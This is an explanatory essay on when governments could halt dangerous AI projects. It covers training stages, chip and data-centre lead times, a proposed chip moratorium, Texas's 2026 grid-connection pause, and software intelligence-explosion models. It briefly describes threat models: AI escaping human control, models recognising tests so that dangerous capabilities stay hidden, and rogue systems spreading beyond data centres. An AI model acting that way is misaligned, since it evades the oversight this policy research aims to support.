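# Pausing AI Projects Between Training Runs and Hardware Generations

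## What a safety window is and what a halt would have to stop

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence spend much of their time waiting. A new model takes weeks or months to train. Before training can start, someone has to make the specialised chips, ship them, install them in a data centre and connect them to enough electricity.

Some researchers want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI projects. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives four reasons: an AI system with unintended goals could escape human control, malicious people could use one to design a pathogen or attack infrastructure, an arms race could end in war, and a small group could gain extreme power. If a project must wait for its next training run or its next chips, other people may be able to use the wait to stop it. A *safety window* is a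 period in which they still can, because the project has not yet taken its next, more dangerous step.

### From chips to release

An AI project runs on *compute*, the computing power that chips supply. Engineers count it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described clusters of tens of thousands of chips that drew as much power as tens of thousands of American households. It noted that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders of chips.

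Once the data centre works, *pretraining* can begin. The developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. During the run, the developers save *checkpoints*, copies of the unfinished model from which they can resume after a fault or an order to stop. A developer who obeys such an order loses time but keeps nearly all the work, which makes a pause easier to accept and also very easy to reverse.

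Next, in *post-training*, developers train the model further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. They alternate this with tests until the model performs as they want. The model is then ready for *inference*, which means running a trained model to get outputs, whether by the developer's staff or by paying customers. In a public release, the company can keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send requests, or it can make the model "open-weight", so that anyone can download and run it.

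The stages overlap in practice. According to the same group of experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone. So a project that isn't pretraining a model may still be making its existing one more capable.

### What "halt" can mean

A government might want to stop *further improvement*, so that nobody builds a model more capable than the present ones. Such a halt would apply to the supply of chips and data centres, pretraining and post-training, but it can let much other work continue. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between rival countries, divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and lets safety research continue while capability research stops. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute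 Governance* (2025) also focuses mainly on improvement. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt training above a set amount of compute. The proposal includes limits on deploying models among its possible hardware measures, but its main purpose is to act before powerful systems exist.

If a dangerous model already exists, a halt has to stop *that model* from running. This means controlling inference, first inside the company and later wherever customers or thieves have a copy, which is much harder. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the usual type of AI chip) to train and only a few to run. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* estimates that one running copy needs a few dozen. On either figure, a single copy needs well under one per cent of the training cluster.

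Stopping *copies from spreading* is a separate task, because a trained model is a file. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The task begins during training, since each checkpoint is a copy that somebody could steal, and it becomes close to hopeless after an open-weight release, which no one can recall. A state could destroy every copy it holds and still be unable to prove it to a rival, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A rogue system that has stayed inside data centres is technically fairly straightforward to shut down, but Barnett and colleagues are unsure that any method would work on one that has spread across personal computers. Their ideas for further research include cutting off parts of the electrical grid.

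Late hardware mainly delays the development of better models. If the next shipment of chips is six months late, the developer can't start the training run that needed them, but the finished model keeps running on the machines already in place, and its weights are as easy to copy as before. Serving millions of people takes many chips, and Sastry and colleagues expect that most AI compute goes to inference, so a shortage can limit how widely a company deploys a model, though it can't reduce the number of copies to zero.

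This asymmetry is why many proposals focus on training. Barnett argues that it would be far easier never to train a dangerous model than to contain one afterwards. Sastry and colleagues make a similar case for regulating training, arguing that rules on deployment alone would miss small private copies and stolen ones, and that a model could do serious harm inside the company that built it before its release.

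### Natural delays and imposed pauses

A *natural delay* is time that a project spends waiting for training, manufacture, delivery or installation to finish, without anyone having ordered a halt. The developer knows roughly when the wait will end and plans other work around it, such as post-training the current model or testing ideas for the next one.

An *imposed pause* is a stop ordered by a developer, a government or an international agreement. The order determines its scope and end date, provided that someone can enforce it. A natural delay does not stop a project permanently. At most, it leaves time to impose a pause before the project moves on.

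How much time is enough? The following test is a home-made device, not a standard measure from the literature. A delay is usable only if

**length of the delay > time to detect the danger + time to decide + time to carry out the stop.**

In a hypothetical case, a project must wait 90 days before its next training run. Outside evaluators need 60 days to establish that the next model would be dangerous, the government needs 45 days to decide what to do, and inspectors need 10 days to shut the work down. These steps take 115 days in total, so the run would start 25 days before the shutdown was complete. Even an instant shutdown would come too late, because detecting the danger and deciding what to do would still take 105 days. But if the evaluators had finished before the wait began, the remaining steps would take 55 days, leaving 35 to spare.

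The left-hand side should measure the time until the next *dangerous* step. If post-training the existing model could be enough to make it dangerous, the usable delay ends at that step, however late the new chips are.

Detection is the hardest quantity to estimate. Barnett points out that nobody knows what capabilities a system will have before its developers train it, and that people may recognise a threshold only after they have passed it. Tests on finished models are also imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that more often distinguish a test from real use, which could hide a dangerous capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that outsiders might see almost nothing of rapid progress inside a laboratory until the company decided to deploy something. Barnett therefore proposes acting early and not waiting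 for clear signals. In terms of the test, this means deciding before detection, which shortens the sum a great deal. But governments would sometimes restrain systems that would have turned out to be harmless.

Gan's model includes a similar test. His *response window* is the time that a secret advance by the trailing country would take to reach the frozen frontier, minus the time the other country needs to put its response into effect. The model handles detection separately, as monitoring that both countries have to pay for. Gan assumes that installed compute keeps growing during a pause even when everyone complies. A country that starts cheating late in the pause therefore has more chips and needs less time, which shrinks the window. The model's numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible wherever chip deliveries continue, so a response plan that is fast enough in the first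 month of a pause could be too slow two years later.

### When hardware is the limit

Whether waiting for chips slows a project depends on what the project is short of. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg discussed this point in an October 2010 conference talk on *takeoff*, the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later classified takeoffs as slow if they take decades to centuries, moderate if they take months to years, and fast if they take minutes to days. The 115-day response described above would be useless against a fast takeoff.

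Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from an argument by several well-known AI researchers. These researchers argued that low-cost computer hardware would soon match the human brain, that programmers would work out the software within a few decades after that, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive around the middle of the century. Critics usually attacked the second step, since having fast hardware doesn't mean knowing how to write the program. Shulman and Sandberg instead asked how much spare hardware there will be when the first human-level AI works.

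If hardware is the limit, the first such system runs close to the edge of what its builders can afford. They have few machines left over for additional copies, and further growth requires more chips. Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), concludes that this kind of takeoff would be slower and more predictable. If software is the limit, chips keep improving for years after they are good enough, while researchers look for the missing ideas. When someone finds them, hardware is already abundant, and the new system can immediately run in many copies, or at greater speed or size. Sandberg calls this a "hardware overhang" and expects the takeoff to be sudden.

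He had some evidence that software was the bottleneck. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected that research has to happen in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 working for ten. He also mentioned deliberately slowing chip progress as a possible precaution, but wondered who would want it.

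The difference matters a lot for a safety window. A project short of hardware is stuck until its chips arrive, and outsiders can watch for the delivery. They get no comparable warning from a project that is short of ideas, and withholding new chips from it does little if its old ones are sufficient.

Present-day models only partly fit the 2010 picture, in which Sandberg assumed that builders at the limit of their hardware would have little left for extra copies. Training now takes so much more compute than running a model that a company can use all its hardware for training and still have an enormous surplus for inference the day the run ends. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the freed chips could run "millions" of copies. So a hardware-limited project may still produce an overhang. The effect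 is weaker if each copy needs more compute to do its work. If each needs a hundred times as much, the same chips can run only one per cent as many. A further question is how much those copies could improve AI algorithms without new hardware, in what researchers call a software feedback loop.

### Why policy aims at compute

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, and they rate each ingredient, along with the finished model, on four properties.

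| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is *detectable* because a large cluster needs a building the size of several football fields, heavy cooling and its own power supply. However, an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show which model is running there. Compute is also *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, if necessary by pulling out the cable. Algorithms, by contrast, are hard to keep from others. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.

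Compute is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, so a law or treaty can set a numerical limit. Its supply is also *concentrated*, so a government that wants to track new chips has few factories to watch. In 2024 a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia held more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

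The bottom row of the table matters for the other two meanings of "halt". A trained model is hard to detect and measure, so a policy that works well against the next training run is much less effective against a system that already exists.

Even for training, a limit on compute becomes less effective over time. Extra inference can raise a model's performance after training, although MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the returns diminish and that extra inference does not completely break such limits. Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs ten times the permitted compute today would fit under the limit in about two years at the low estimate, or about seven months at the high estimate.

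## How long new hardware takes to arrive and what withholding it would do

A company that orders AI chips today will wait months for them, and may wait well over a year if it also needs a new data centre. How much this delay helps anyone who wants to stop a dangerous project depends on where in the supply chain they can act and what the company can do with its existing chips in the meantime.

### From order to useful work

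An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer in a factory, or *fab*, where machines build up its circuits layer by layer. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, estimated that this takes about 12 weeks for an average chip and 14 to 20 weeks for an advanced one, and that packaging and testing take about six more. These figures are old and cover all kinds of chips, but Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, gives a consistent estimate that printing a stock of new chips takes "many months".

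AI chips are harder to package than most chips. The processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it to feed it data quickly, and those stacks come from other factories. Both can be made at the same time, but packaging can't start until both arrive. Other companies then build the finished chips into servers and racks with networking and cooling.

Buildings and electricity usually take longer. ERCOT (2026), which runs most of the Texas power grid, makes some developers attest to their arrangements for equipment with a lead time of 18 months or more. Its current group study of large new electricity users took submissions in July 2026 and should produce results by 9 April 2027, about nine months later. ERCOT must also include a large site in a quarterly check of the grid's stability before the site can switch on. Sites in the August 2026 check are expected to get power in the first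 quarter of 2027, five to eight months later. Finally, engineers commission the site by testing the power, cooling and network together before they are used for a long training run.

| Step | Duration | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating an advanced chip | 14 to 20 weeks | Runs alongside memory production and construction |
| Packaging and testing | About 6 weeks | Follows fabrication, runs alongside construction |
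| Slowest equipment for the site | 18 months or more | Runs alongside chip production and the grid study |
| Grid study (Texas) | About 9 months | Runs alongside equipment orders |
| Stability check to first power (Texas) | 5 to 8 months | Runs alongside the last stage of construction |
| New fab, if existing ones are full | Years | Comes before any of its chips |

The steps overlap, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of their durations. If a developer orders chips and equipment on the same day, and the chips take six months and the equipment takes 18, it waits about 18 months plus commissioning. If it already has an empty hall with power, it waits only for the chips. So for a company starting from nothing, the site is normally the longest step. A new fab takes even longer, but few projects have to wait for one.

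Companies order chips continuously, so new ones arrive every month even when each order has a long lead time. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. A large AI developer may be waiting for thousands of chips and still receive new ones every week.

If a government tries to impose a pause by banning new chip orders, deliveries may continue for half a year because the fabs are still finishing old orders. Refusing to connect a finished data centre to the grid takes effect immediately, but only at that site.

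### When a generation of chips is late

In August 2024 Nvidia told investors that it had changed the design of a mask, one of the templates for printing circuits, for its next generation of chips, Blackwell, because too few of the chips were usable. Press reports had put the delay at three months or more, and Nvidia expected to increase production in the quarter ending in January 2025.

During the delay, Nvidia's customers bought more of the previous generation, Hopper, and the company's data-centre revenue rose from $26.3 billion in the quarter ending in July 2024 to $30.8 billion in the next one. Customers got less performance per chip and per watt than the new generation would have given them, but their total computing power kept growing.

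Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale in 2026. Epoch AI found hints that the growth of new computing capacity was slowing, and suggested that a lull between chip generations might be the cause. Nvidia had begun to ship its new Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by the quarter ending in July. However, the slowdown was not statistically significant, and Broadcom's shipments grew. It shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs in the third quarter than in the second, and their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

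A late hardware generation is a poor substitute for an imposed pause. It would create a real gap only if the delay affected several suppliers at once and interrupted the supply of older chips as well as new ones.

### Three feedback loops with different delays

So far, humans have ordered, designed and made the chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill ask what happens if AI takes over that work and the better AI that results does it even faster. They distinguish three such feedback loops, each with a built-in delay before one improvement can contribute to the next.

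| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, data and post-training | About 3 months to train a new model, much less for post-training | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and chipmaking machines | Months to fit the technology into fabs, then many months to print chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Build and run more fabs, using robots | Years to build a fab | About 80% |

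The last column gives the authors' rough estimate of the chance that each loop could keep speeding up by itself once AI had taken over all the work. A loop speeds up if doubling the effort more than doubles the result, because each doubling then takes less time than the one before. The estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the overall chances are lower.

The software loop can produce improvements well before the hardware loop does. Suppose that AI automates software research and chip design on the same day, that a new model takes three months to train, and that a better chip takes a year to reach data centres. The software loop can then run four times before the first better chip arrives. The authors also expect software research to be automated first, because all of it happens on computers and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows. Much of the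 knowledge needed for chipmaking passes between specialists outside those companies.

The delays within a loop vary too. Fabs can often start printing a new Nvidia design straight away. An improvement to ASML's lithography machines takes longer, because someone has to build the new machines and install them in the fabs first.

Withholding chips would interrupt the second and third loops. On these estimates, they are the most likely to keep accelerating, but they are also slow and easy for outsiders to see. The software loop would keep running on chips already installed. It has the shortest safety window, with perhaps three months between new models and less between rounds of post-training.

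The value of withholding new hardware depends on how far software can advance without it. In one scenario that the authors find plausible, software and chip technology together can't make progress accelerate, and it continues at first at about its 2020 to 2024 pace. In another, a burst of software progress slows after improving efficiency about a thousandfold, and further progress has to wait for industry. Control over chips would be very valuable in both cases, because AI far beyond human ability would come only after long delays. In a third scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to make chips and build fabs much faster. A plan that relied on today's construction times would then fail when people needed it.

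### What a stop in deliveries would forgo

Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold in two years. If growth is steady, a stop in deliveries lasting *m* months forgoes a factor of

**10^(m/24).**

After six months, the world would have had about 1.8 times as much compute without the stop, and after twelve months about 3.2 times as much.

More recent data point to slower growth. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about six times in 2023. This measures new capacity, not the installed stock, but if sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total will grow at the same rate, because recent sales make up most of it. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a similar figure for compute capacity, which had grown 2.6 times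 in a year. The tenfold forecast was still reasonable when Barnett and colleagues used it, because an earlier Epoch AI estimate had total capacity growing 3.3 times a year since 2022, which is close to the forecast.

| Length of stop | Tenfold in two years | 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 24 months | 10 | 6.8 |

The change makes little difference to a short stop but reduces what a two-year stop would forgo by about a third. If chipmaking resumes at its old level and then grows at its old rate, the world's compute stays *m* months behind where it would otherwise have been. If fabs keep running during the stop and store their chips, most of that lag can disappear when deliveries resume.

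None of these factors reduces the existing stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI compute at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the count dates from January 2026 and the chips would need over ten gigawatts of electricity. Barnett's higher estimate for training a frontier model was 100,000 chips, which is less than one per cent of that stock.

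A year without deliveries would therefore leave enough hardware for many frontier training runs, or for much larger ones if somebody could bring the chips together. That would be hard because the chips belong to different companies in different countries and many are already in use serving customers, but a rich company or a government could buy or requisition many of them. The working stock is somewhat smaller than the total in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which counts chips sold or shipped, including some that may still lack a building or power.

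### Stopping production at the fabs

Barnett and colleagues propose intervening further up the supply chain. Under their *chip production moratorium*, governments would stop the production of new AI compute worldwide, but existing chips could stay where they are. The proposal rests on the guess that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and that near-term progress will probably depend on having much more hardware.

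The main attraction of a moratorium on making cutting-edge chips is that rivals could check it. A country would only have to show that it isn't making the chips, whereas most agreements about AI would require it to show what it is computing, which is hard to do without revealing secrets. Dozens of advanced fabs make these chips, and fabs are expensive, large and fragile. Barnett and colleagues say a rival could confirm a shutdown with satellite images and measurements of electricity use, and they see no technological obstacle to this or to spotting a new fab under construction.

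Verification would be harder if the fabs stayed open to make other products. Advanced fabs also make processors for phones and laptops, and satellite images don't show which kind of chip a fab is making. Inspectors would have to go inside and check which designs were in production. The authors rate fab inspections as only moderately ready, and give the same rating to controls on lithography machines, silicon wafers and other supplies. Governments would have to choose between a moratorium that is easy to verify but also stops production of many other chips, and a narrower one that requires letting inspectors from rival countries into highly secretive factories.

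Barnett and colleagues add that a state might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort. They think this possibility could persuade rivals to agree on one. It could also lead rivals to stockpile chips or protect their fabs, which would make a later moratorium less effective.

Timing matters more for this plan than for most others, because the moratorium freezes the stock at whatever size it has reached. Starting from 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and growing 2.6 times a year, the stock would reach about 39 million in January 2027 and about 100 million a year later. If a dangerous system needs ten times the compute that exists today, governments would have 24 months to act before that much hardware existed at the rate Barnett and colleagues cite, and about 29 months at the newer rate of 2.6 times a year. Timing therefore matters at either rate. If the newer rate has held since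 the paper came out in the summer of 2025, the stock has already grown almost fourfold.

The moratorium would also take effect gradually. If six months' worth of finished chips were waiting for servers, buildings or power when the last fab closed, the number of chips in use would grow by a factor of about 1.6 before levelling off. Governments could prevent this by seizing the waiting chips or refusing to connect them, but they would then need to track shipments as well as monitor fabs.

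According to the proposal, limits on existing chips and on algorithmic research would help but may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI "by decades". That seems too optimistic unless the moratorium begins very early or a shortage of chips also slows algorithmic research. Even if algorithms improved only threefold a year, the low estimate Barnett cites, they would make up for a hundredfold shortfall in hardware in a little over four years.

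### The Texas pause of 2026

No government has tried a chip moratorium, but Texas has interrupted the last step in bringing new chips into use, connecting data centres to the grid. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres applying to connect to the ERCOT grid, and said none could move forward until the audit was complete.

The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) reported requests for over 474 gigawatts of new connections, more than five times the grid's record peak, with about 90 per cent of them coming from data centres. Abbott wanted to know how much water and power the projects would use, whether they relied on public money, who owned them, and how they would affect their neighbours. His reasons had nothing to do with dangerous AI.

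The same day, ERCOT suspended its group study of large users and stopped approving the switch-on of data centres and cryptocurrency mines that needed 75 megawatts or more. Seventeen sites had completed every other step and were due to switch on by the end of the year. Over five years, their combined peak demand would reach 6,608 megawatts, about two-thirds of what all the AI chips in Epoch's January count needed. Some of that capacity may be for cryptocurrency or ordinary cloud computing, so it isn't a measure of AI compute lost.

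In the test for a usable delay, the time to carry out the stop was less than a day, because ERCOT already had to approve each connection and only had to withhold its approval. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reported that ERCOT expected finding out about the projects to take much longer, several months but less than nine.

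The pause had large gaps:

- Data centres that already had power kept running.
- Sites of between 25 and 75 megawatts could still connect, although ERCOT asked them for information. In April there had been 157 such projects, with a combined demand of about 8,766 megawatts.
- About 50 Texas counties lie outside the ERCOT region, and National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised that projects there might be exempt. So might projects that generate all their power on site.

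KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres faced possible delays. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) cited an estimate by the research firm BNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion. But the order did not apply to chip fabs, and a company with chips waiting for a Texas site could send them to another state, so other places might gain some of the capacity Texas lost.

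ERCOT also tried to keep the pause from causing further delays. Under its own rules, sites would have dropped out of the quarterly stability checks and missed their planned dates even if the audit had finished in time. ERCOT asked for an exception to include them provisionally, so that the checks could continue during the audit. This is sensible for a grid operator, but in a pause meant to slow dangerous AI, it would let developers catch up on paperwork and switch on their sites as soon as the pause ended.

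Abbott's second order was harder to enforce. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres until ERCOT had finished. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, campaign groups noticed in October that some construction permits were still going through. The regulator suspended those permits, shut down its whole automated filing system and made applicants submit on paper. It had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, before ERCOT had published its findings.

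The halt on grid connections lasted longer. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT had sorted the queue in September, though, and many of the requests turned out to be weak. It provisionally placed 204 projects, demanding 66.4 gigawatts, in its most advanced category and another 158 in a category that needs further study. It excluded 373 projects, demanding 302.2 gigawatts, from the group study. A government that counted every request as a future data centre would have greatly overestimated how much it was holding back.

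KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that 95 per cent of projects had answered the audit by 3 December. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present its findings a week later. But Abbott had lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. So the halt, which ERCOT had expected to last less than nine months, could continue for reasons that have little to do with the audit.

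## Whether AI can keep improving on the hardware already installed

Late chip deliveries won't prevent a dangerous system if better algorithms can produce one on the chips already installed. This is the main objection to relying on hardware delays, and it gets much stronger if AI takes over the research, because the researchers are then software and their number can grow without anyone building a data centre.

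### How the software feedback loop works

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an AI that can do all the work of the people who develop AI. By "software" they mean everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools around a finished model. The loop runs like this:

1. A company finishes training the AI and uses the same chips to run copies of it as researchers.
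2. The copies find an improvement, for example a way to do the same work with half the compute.
3. The same chips can now run twice as many copies, or the company can use the saving to train a more capable model.
4. The larger or better workforce looks for the next improvement.

But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each one costs more work than the last.

Eth and Davidson show the two forces with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need three months for the first of these doublings, and four AIs need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. If each doubling instead takes only one and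 a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Efficiency would in theory become infinite after eight months, though in reality the process would run into physical limits at some point.

Which of the two happens depends on the *returns* to software research, meaning the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Returns above 1 give an explosion and returns below 1 give a fizzle. In the simplest version, each doubling takes

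**2^(1/returns − 1)**

times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 30 days and returns are 3, the first five doublings take about 73 days. With returns of 0.7, they take about 300 days.

Even the fizzle would be a problem for anyone relying on a hardware pause, because five doublings would make software about 30 times better in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the recent yearly growth in AI capacity from chips and software together, and it would start from a system that could already do AI research.

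Eth and Davidson estimate returns by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew. Their estimate is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. After adding a rough allowance for improvements that these figures leave out, they guess that returns are between 1 and 4. But researchers made the past gains while their supply of chips was growing every year. To account for constant hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether the loop would speed up.

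### The compute bottleneck

AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips. A million brilliant researchers can't do much if they all have to queue for the same machines. Economists express this with a formula that they also use for factories:

**Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)**

Here Y is research output, or the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The exponent r, which is a different quantity from the returns above, measures how easily labour can stand in for compute. If r is zero or higher, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If r is below zero, L^r shrinks towards nothing as L grows, and only the compute term remains. Output can then never rise above

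**a^(1/r) × K.**

If today's K, L and Y are all 1 and a is 0.5, then r = −1 gives a ceiling of 0.5^(−1), or 2 times today's output. With r = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's output. The table applies the formula to larger and larger AI workforces.

| r | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
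| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |

Estimates of r from the rest of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI has used an estimate of −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that a software-only takeoff would soon stall. At that value, research could never go more than about six times as fast as today, and it would then slow down as ideas became harder to find.

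Tom Davidson replies to this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note published by Forethought. He argues that the economic estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an AI workforce might grow by factors of thousands. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them cleverer or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times.

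He adds that long-run estimates of r are closer to zero, probably because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. Factories take years to do this, but fast-thinking AI researchers might manage it in days or weeks. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. If a model takes half the compute to train, they can test twice as many. A company that can't run large experiments can still run small ones or improve the tools around an existing model. A shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked all of these routes.

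Some evidence supports the argument about small experiments. Eth and Davidson report that OpenAI accurately predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Davidson's claim about the ceiling is weaker because it rests on his judgement about a situation nobody has seen. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He admits that a sceptic can accept a low ceiling.

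Davidson concludes there is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite any bottleneck, software improvements alone could within a year match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure this trade-off inside AI companies. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, which equals 1/(1 − r). If it is above 1, labour can replace compute and there is no ceiling, but if it is below 1, there is one.

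They got opposite answers from two versions of the calculation. The elasticity was 2.58 when they measured compute in raw operations, so AI researchers could largely make up for missing chips. It was −0.10 when they measured compute in experiments close to the size of the largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

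The versions disagree because the largest models grew quickly. The price of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought far more operations per employee, which looks like substitution. But a near-frontier experiment needed so many more operations each year that its price rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which looks as though they had no alternative.

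Davidson answers the second version. Over the past ten years, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

The data are too thin to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the result for those experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The higher estimate is fragile too. When they calculated compute prices another way, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1.

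### Forethought's forecast

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60 per cent that a software explosion would pack more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 per cent that it would pack in more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, when half of the improvement came from extra compute and half from software. The paper's simulation adds no compute, so three years of progress takes six years' worth of software improvement.

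These probabilities apply only once AI can do all AI research, and say nothing about when that will happen. The simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much research labour. It then draws its main assumptions at random from wide ranges:

| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
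| Returns to software research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Progress possible before software reaches its limits, at the recent pace | 6 years | 11 years | 16 years |

The median estimate for returns involves a lot of guesswork. It starts at 1.4, the figure for image recognition, doubles because better training also makes models more capable, and rises again to about 4 to account for post-training. It then falls to 1.2 because experiments would get no new compute and researchers would already have used up many of the easier ideas. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps end at about 0.6, which would mean that progress fizzles out.

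The forecast also sets r to zero, which means it has no compute ceiling, and this assumption matters even more for hardware delays. With r = −0.4, 900 times the labour would still speed up research almost fivefold, which is within Forethought's range for the initial jump. But the ceiling would then be so close that further improvements could hardly add to the pace, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. The simulation also leaves out any pause for safety checks or legal advice. The 60 per cent forecast therefore assumes that bottlenecks are mild and that nobody tries to stop the loop.

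### Evidence from 2026

By 2026, AI was doing part of the research, so researchers could compare these models with it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how useful each improvement in AI must be for the loop to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

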